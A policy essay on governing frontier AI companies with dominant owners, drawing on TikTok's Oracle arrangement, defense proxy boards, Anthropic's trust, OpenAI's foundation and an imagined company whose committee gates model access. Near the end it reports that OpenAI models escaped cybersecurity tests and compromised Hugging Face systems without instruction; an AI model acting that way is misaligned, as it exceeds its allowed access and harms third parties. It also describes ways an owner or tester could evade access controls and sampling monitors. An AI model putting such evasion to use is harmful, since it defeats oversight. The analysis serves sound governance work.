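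ByteDance submitted its last full draft in August 2022. Under the draft, a new subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security would manage Americans' data and other sensitive parts of the service. The government would approve the subsidiary's directors, who would have to be independent of ByteDance. This arrangement resembled a proxy agreement, except that it covered only some of TikTok's business.

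Oracle, an American cloud company, would store American users' data, inspect the source code, build the app from the inspected code and deliver it to the app stores. Other outside firms would audit the arrangement, and the government could have the service suspended if TikTok broke certain promises. TikTok began carrying out much of the plan without a signed agreement and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it.

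The government did not accept the draft. Officials later told the courts that some data about Americans would still go to China, and that ByteDance's executives would keep some influence over the US business and stay in frequent contact with its managers. They also doubted that anyone could detect a violation. TikTok's code contained about two billion lines, and the government said Oracle had estimated that reviewing it would take three years.

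To finish in three years, Oracle would have had to review about 1.8 million lines a day, even if nobody changed the code. But ByteDance's engineers, many of them in China, were constantly updating it. Reviewers could concentrate on the most sensitive parts and on recent changes, as security teams normally do, but they would have to know which parts were sensitive, and an engineer hiding a harmful change would try to put it where reviewers were less likely to look.

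TikTok argued that the government had stopped negotiating without explaining what was wrong with the draft, and that Oracle, auditors and independent directors together provided strong enough oversight. Congress disagreed, and in April 2024 it passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it by January 19, 2025.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law in December 2024. The judges deferred to the government's view that the draft agreement would not give it enough protection. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, relying on the risk to Americans' data. It did not require the government to choose the least restrictive solution.

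Neither court tested whether Oracle could have done the job. The rulings show that judges will accept well-supported official doubts about an insulation agreement, which is weaker evidence against such agreements than a failed trial run would be. Nobody ever ran the full arrangement under a signed agreement with the government monitoring it.

President Trump postponed enforcement of the law several times while investors negotiated. In January 2026 a joint venture took over much of the US business. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 percent, and other investors hold the rest. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the joint venture's seven directors are American. The joint venture controls data protection and content moderation, while companies under ByteDance kept advertising and online shopping.

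TikTok's American joint venture uses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm under a license and said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data. The new owners have reduced ByteDance's voting power, but somebody still has to examine software that came from ByteDance, and Oracle is still responsible for checking the system's security. The deal was completed nearly five and a half years after the first order to sell.

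### Where an AI company differs from TikTok

TikTok's code needed so much checking because engineers at the owner under suspicion wrote it. Anthropic's code is written by its own engineers, not Amazon's. If the fear is that Amazon will use its position to obtain a private model, an overseer needs to know who can give the engineers instructions and who has access to the weights, but does not have to search every line of code for something Amazon has hidden. Google DeepMind is closer to TikTok, because its staff work for the parent company and its models depend on the parent's software and computers.

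An AI company is harder to inspect if the person under suspicion runs it. Reviewers can read TikTok's source code, though it would take them years. They cannot tell what an AI model will do by reading its weights, and tests can miss a hidden loyalty. The government therefore could not solve this problem by hiring a company to review the files, as Oracle has reviewed TikTok's.

The TikTok case also supports putting the people who make a sensitive product under independent management, rather than leaving them under the owner and inspecting their work. A frontier AI company that is run independently of its investors has mostly done this already. Its remaining problem is that an investor or founder may be able to dismiss the managers.

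### Could a standing board act as fast as management?

Ownership insulation changes who makes a company's decisions, but it does not have to require government approval for each one. Proxy holders sit on the board all year. If an owner demanded that the company sell a model that had failed a safety test, they could refuse the same day without first consulting DCSA. In a founder-run company, a few powerful people already make decisions quickly, and an insulated company could do the same with different people.

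This answers much of the objection about speed, but the board would have to work differently from the radar maker's. Its members could not wait for a quarterly meeting, so at least one would have to be available every day, with authority to stop a release until the others could meet. Under the eCFR regulation, DCSA considers how many other boards outside directors and proxy holders serve on when deciding whether to approve them. An AI company would probably need people with few other commitments, and it would have to pay them accordingly.

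The companies have agreed to create something that looks similar. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Trump called it "morally binding". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes its four layers:

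- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that date, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

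Even if the committees meet on time, they will do so 124 days after the signing. Anthropic made five of the announcements in the table in a period of the same length, from February to June. Much of the delay comes from setting up a new body, though, and an existing committee could meet much sooner.

Lack of independence is the bigger problem, because the accord lets all owners keep their votes. Elon Musk can replace the directors on SpaceX's committee if he dislikes their conclusions. Such a committee may catch engineers' mistakes, but it is poorly placed to refuse the person who controls the company.

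### Decisions that need technical evidence

Some decisions depend mainly on who is asking. If an investor wants an unrestricted copy of a model for its own business, a board can refuse without knowing much about how the model works. Deciding whether to release a powerful model is harder because the board needs to know whether the safeguards work.

Anthropic faced a question of this kind in June, when it had a new classifier for Fable 5 and wanted to restore access. If independent directors had controlled the company, they could have read the classifier's test result in a minute, but they would have needed an expert to tell them how many attempts the testers had made, whether a slightly different technique still worked, and what happened in the remaining cases. If all the experts reported to a chief executive who wanted the model back on sale, the directors would have depended on the person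 they were supposed to check.

A board could employ its own small technical team with the same access to models as the company's staff. The team could follow each model from the start of development instead of waiting until the company asks to release it, which would save more time than speeding up the directors' own review.

The board could also decide many routine cases in advance. It might allow any upgrade that keeps the existing safeguards and scores below a set level on tests for dangerous abilities. The company could then release a slightly better programming model without a board meeting. The defense regulation similarly lets an agency agree to all future access to one category of information. But a model might develop an ability that the tests didn't measure, or a manager might choose easier tests, so the technical team would need the power to take a case out of the routine process.

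The company would also need a rule for when the directors had not decided by the planned release date. Letting the release go ahead would allow an executive to get around them by submitting a huge file of test results the night before, but always waiting would let one indecisive director hold up a harmless product while competitors took its customers. A sensible compromise would let routine upgrades go ahead unless the board objected within a few days, but always require a vote in favor before the company removed safeguards or gave an owner private access. Even if an investor lost its votes, competition would still put pressure on the directors to approve risky releases.

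### Models that nobody has released

A controller can use a model privately without releasing it. The federal framework does little about this use if companies follow the reported advice to submit models close to public release, because an executive could have been using the model for months before the government's 30-day period begins.

The same gap would appear in an ownership agreement that gave independent directors a vote only on releases. They would need notice before anyone outside a model's testing team used it, and an up-to-date list of who has access. The start of a large training run would be a practical time for the first notice, since the company must reserve the computers in advance. The directors could then set conditions for internal use while the model was still in training.

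The company would have to notify the board a second time once the model worked well enough to be useful, even if training had not finished. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and staff can test or use them. If the company told the board only when it had a finished product with a name and a launch date, the directors could learn of the model after the months when secret access was most valuable, because no competitor or customer yet had anything as good.

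## Which parts of the defense model could be kept, and what would have to change?

An AI company could adopt only parts of a proxy agreement. For example, it could require outside directors to have no ties to the owner without requiring a proxy holder to approve every meeting with the owner's staff.

The table has a separate rating for each of seven parts of the defense model. "Usable as it stands" means a company could adopt the measure today if its owner agreed. Binding an unwilling American owner would require a new law in every case.

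| Part of the defense model | Verdict for a frontier AI company | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Directors with no tie to the owner | Usable as it stands | A wider definition of a tie, and more technical knowledge |
| A board committee with its own duties | Usable as it stands | A list of decisions to control, in place of classified information |
| Transfer of the owner's votes | Needs a new legal basis | A narrower transfer that covers only the dangerous decisions |
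| Owner's approval of a few major steps | Fails as written | The owner may veto a sale but may not start one alone |
| Limits on contact with the owner | Fails as a general rule | Controls on certain requests, whoever makes them |
| Annual certification | Needs a new legal basis | An agency to receive it, and prompt notice of important events |
| Government remedies | Fail | Penalties that do not depend on government contracts |

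The rule on directors transfers most easily because a company can write it into its charter. DCSA looks for ties to the company or its owner, but an AI company would also have to watch for directors who own shares in its main cloud supplier or hope for a job in the administration. Finding people with the right knowledge would be harder. Pandya summarizes Verstein's finding that defense boards have filled up with people who have strong national security ties and sometimes little business experience. A retired general who knows how to protect a secret may still be unable to judge whether a model's safeguards work.

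The short list of decisions that a proxy agreement leaves to the owner would be dangerous at an AI company. The owner can start a sale of assets as well as block one, so it could sell the model weights to another of its businesses. A veto over sales is enough to protect the owner's investment, so the agreement could also require the independent directors to approve any sale.

Annual certification is useful mainly because the report goes to DCSA, a federal agency. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so an executive who signs a false report takes a personal risk. That risk would be smaller if the report went only to the company's own board.

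The defense model's remedies need the most work. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what has happened. If the radar maker breaches its agreement, the government can move its classified contracts to another firm, but nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights. An AI company therefore has to prevent improper access. The government's existing tools are also crude. After the June export order took two models offline for 18 days, Rasser (2026) called for a middle course in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

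### What can Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation block?

Two leading companies have already given important votes to people who don't receive the profits. Anthropic (2026) described the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as independent of its managers and investors when Ben Bernanke joined them in July. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trust's main power is to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, adds that the trust can stop company decisions. It seems able to do so only indirectly, because Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). If the founders wanted to give an investor private use of a new model,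 the trustees could not forbid it themselves, but they could urge the directors they chose to vote against it and replace any who refused.

The trustees may at least hear about some decisions in advance. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examined the certificate of incorporation in force in early October, before the company's listing. The certificate required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But this requirement might not apply to a founder who used the model inside the company, since that would not be a transfer.

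The trust can also lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. When loops wrote, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May, which left three trust directors and three others. The trust's directors could not have outvoted the others even if all three agreed, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some freedom to refuse a profitable request. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis compares this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had distrusted him, while directors of a public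 benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. However, experts told the Associated Press, which wrote the article, that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Delaware law also lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over that balance, so members of the public cannot sue.

Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve on the board.

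OpenAI's committee can stop a release, a right Anthropic's trustees don't have. But stopping a release would not by itself prevent an OpenAI executive from using the model privately. The committee is also part of the Foundation's board, which had largely the same members as the company's board when these arrangements began. If those directors wanted to weaken the committee, its chair would have few allies.

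OpenAI's board used its strongest power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Altman returned four days later after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. People still dispute what happened, though an independent review found a breakdown in trust.

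The investors had no votes on that board. Microsoft, the most important of them, had offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, so the directors might have been left with hardly any staff. A proxy agreement would not have removed this pressure.

### Who gains the power that the owner loses?

Pandya bases the argument that insulation gives governments control on foreign-investment rules, which already work through company boards. All eleven jurisdictions in the study except Brazil have such rules. Their laws often treat the right to appoint a director as a sign of control. When officials are worried about a foreign investor, they may demand their own say over the directors, which gives the government some control by the laws' own definition.

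Formal orders are rare. US presidents blocked or undid one deal in the system's first 36 years and have intervened in nine more since 2012. Pandya thinks companies respond mostly to the constant threat of a review. This kind of influence also attracts less criticism than a "golden share", a share that gives the government a veto over certain company decisions.

Managers can benefit too. When Singapore-based Broadcom tried to take over the American chip designer Qualcomm, Qualcomm's board resisted and asked CFIUS for a review. President Trump blocked the takeover in 2018. The legal scholar Amy Deen Westbrook, whom Pandya cites, argues that directors can seek these reviews to protect their own positions. The founders of an AI company might use an ownership law to get rid of an investor who criticized them.

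Pandya writes about foreign investors, who can often abandon a deal if they dislike the government's conditions. An American founder under a compulsory law would not have that choice, which makes the warning about government control more serious. Letting one department choose all the independent directors would be unwise, especially if that department might want the models for itself.

Congress has divided the power to choose a company's directors before. Under the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, the president appointed three of the 15 directors of Comsat, a private satellite company. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected the remaining six.

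### A redesign for a company with an American owner

Suppose an American investor owns a hedge fund and 70 percent of Tamarack, an imaginary AI company. Suppose also that Congress passes a law that applies to any AI company with a dominant owner once the company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or once government tests find that one of its models could carry out a serious cyberattack. The law applies whether or not the company has a government contract.

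After that, the law covers everything Tamarack develops, including smaller models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a good reason to regulate companies instead of individual models. Companies already make small changes to a model's weights almost every week.

The law leaves most of the business to the investor, who can set budgets and prices, receive dividends, elect most of the board, and hire or fire the chief executive. An independent committee must approve only four kinds of decision:

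- giving anyone outside the testing team access to an unreleased model, or to a version without its usual safeguards;
- training or instructing a model to favor a particular person, company or political party;
- dismissing safety staff, moving them to other work or cutting their budget;
- copying, selling or moving the weights.

The committee has five directors. A bipartisan federal commission appoints two, shareholders unconnected to the investor elect two, and Tamarack's technical staff elect one. Only a court can remove a director mid-term, and only for serious misconduct. Approval always takes three votes, even when seats are empty, so leaving a seat unfilled can't help the investor.

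The committee also has its own technical staff. Two people must approve any new access to the weights or to an unreleased model, and one of them works for the committee.

The investor would lose much less than the radar maker's parent loses under a proxy agreement. The narrower restriction would be easier to defend in court, but it would leave the investor more ways to pressure the company.

### What happens when the owner gives an order?

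In March, Tamarack finishes a model that finds software flaws better than any competitor's. The investor realizes that the hedge fund could use the model to find out which listed companies have serious weaknesses and then bet against their shares. The investor tells the chief executive to give the fund six months of private access with the safeguards switched off.

The chief executive agrees and approves the account. The second approver, an engineer who works for the committee, finds no committee decision authorizing it and refuses. Only the committee can replace the engineer at Tamarack, whereas the chief executive of an ordinary company could do so that afternoon.

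The committee meets on Wednesday. The investor argues that the fund would be a useful test customer, but the technical staff explain that the model would also write code to exploit the flaws it found. The directors refuse by four votes to one and send a record of the request and their reasons to the federal commission.

The investor can still dismiss the chief executive, and the next one may be more willing to help the investor quietly. The law permits the dismissal because a majority owner who could not choose the managers would have lost control of the ordinary business.

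The easiest way around the committee is to use an existing account. Someone on the testing team could run the fund's questions as if they were tests. The access list would not change, so the second approver would have no request to review.

The committee would need to inspect how people used the model as well as who could use it. Suppose 300 testers each make 200 requests a day, and the committee's staff read a random 1 percent of those 60,000 requests, or 600 a day. If a tester slipped in 50 requests for the fund, the sample would have about a 60 percent chance (0.99^50) of missing all of them. Automated searches could catch more, but a question about flaws in a bank's software looks much the same whether a tester asks it for testing or for a hedge fund.

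The investor could also wait until the public release and send a huge number of requests through the fund's ordinary account. Even with safeguards, the public version might find enough flaws to be profitable. Or the fund could hire Tamarack's best engineers, who would bring their knowledge with them.

The committee itself could fail. The investor might sell shares to friends who appear unconnected, then help elect two sympathetic directors. Those directors would need only one more vote, which the federal appointees might supply if the investor were also an ally of the president. Requiring members from both parties would help less if the president could dismiss commissioners at will, and the Supreme Court has been giving presidents more freedom to do that.

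Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a way to find some of these weaknesses. They consider the power to stop a system unproven until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. Tamarack's committee could arrange for an outsider to submit a forbidden request in the investor's name once or twice a year, without warning the approvers. If the account opened, the committee would learn about the problem before a real request arrived. The test would be less useful against a president and an owner who were working together.

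### How could the government enforce such a law?

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied seven American systems that make companies meet security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such systems work less well without capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance or effective penalties. The table compares the three systems they propose for AI security with voluntary cooperation.

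| Approach | Who would run it | Main penalties | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Increasing penalties, and suspension of operations | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | The General Services Administration | Loss of approval | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other groups | Loss of certification, and publicity | Medium to low | Low |
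| Voluntary cooperation | The companies, with government help | None | Low | None |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on the case studies, interviews and earlier research. They concern protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and tampering, so they do not directly predict how well a company would resist its owner, though the same differences in legal power would matter there too.

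Approval for federal use would be as easy to avoid as the defense rules. Industry certification would be even weaker against a dominant owner, because the owner could tell the company to withdraw. Tamarack's committee would need something like the compulsory standards.

That approach would also provide penalties stronger than a letter but weaker than a shutdown. If Tamarack forgot to record a minor request, the agency could order it to correct its procedures. If the chief executive opened the fund's account without approval, the agency could impose a fine. If the investor kept trying, the agency could ask a court to suspend the investor's votes, much as bank regulators can stop a banned shareholder from voting for directors.

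The RAND design also includes quarterly risk reports and whistleblower protection. Tamarack's testers would probably be the first to notice strange requests from a colleague, so whistleblower protection might do more to expose the investor than any report the company wrote itself.

### Would other tools work better?

Many dangers from AI have little to do with who owns the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models escaped from cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack that company. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, model hosts and distributors, and users to secure the systems they control.

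Duties like these apply whoever owns the company, and they also cover people who misuse a model they have bought. They protect against accidents and outside criminals better than rules about voting shares do. But they would not stop Tamarack's investor, who wants private access to a system that the company may have secured perfectly against everyone else. Laws against hacking, fraud or election interference could punish some of what an owner did with a model, but often only after the harm, and only if someone found out.

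Antitrust law can reduce the advantage an owner gains from controlling one company. It already prohibits most people from serving as directors of two competing corporations. It can also pressure an investor to give up its place in a boardroom. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining its investment. If several companies had equally strong models, Tamarack's investor would have less to gain from secret access.

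Antitrust enforcement is a stronger remedy for dependence on Amazon, Google or Microsoft than for misuse by a founder. An antitrust case usually has to show harm to competition, and a founder who used a private model to influence an election might not have harmed any competitor. Breaking up a large AI company could also leave several owners with powerful models instead of one.

Outside inspection would address the problem more directly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have government agencies define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each, then have independent examiners work inside the companies. The idea comes partly from another part of the defense system, the Defense Contract Management Agency, which places its staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. Examiners at Tamarack could see the testers' requests every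 day instead of waiting for an annual meeting.

This may be a more useful defense precedent for AI than the proxy agreement. An examiner can watch a founder who runs the company as easily as they can watch an investor who doesn't, and no shareholder has to give up votes. However, an examiner who finds a problem still needs someone with the authority to stop it. At a company whose owner can dismiss every director, that person would have to be a regulator or a judge.

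Ball proposes a voluntary system of private inspection. The government would authorize several competing organizations to certify AI companies. A company that met their standards would be protected from certain lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Ball argues that competing organizations could adapt faster than a single regulator, and the proposal includes safeguards against companies choosing the least demanding one.

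The offer would appeal to companies that fear large lawsuits, including those with no interest in government contracts. It could also support ownership insulation if the certifiers required independent directors. But because it is voluntary, an owner planning to misuse a model could decline the protection.

Licensing would be much harder to avoid. If the law required a license to train the most powerful models, every frontier AI company would need one, however few government contracts it had. Congress could make a committee like Tamarack's a condition of the license.

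A license would also give the government great power over companies that had done nothing wrong. A formal license with public criteria and a right of appeal would at least be fairer than the unpublished framework that Conner describes. But an administration that wanted a model without restrictions could threaten to delay the company's next license, and the independent directors would have to decide whether to refuse and risk the delay.
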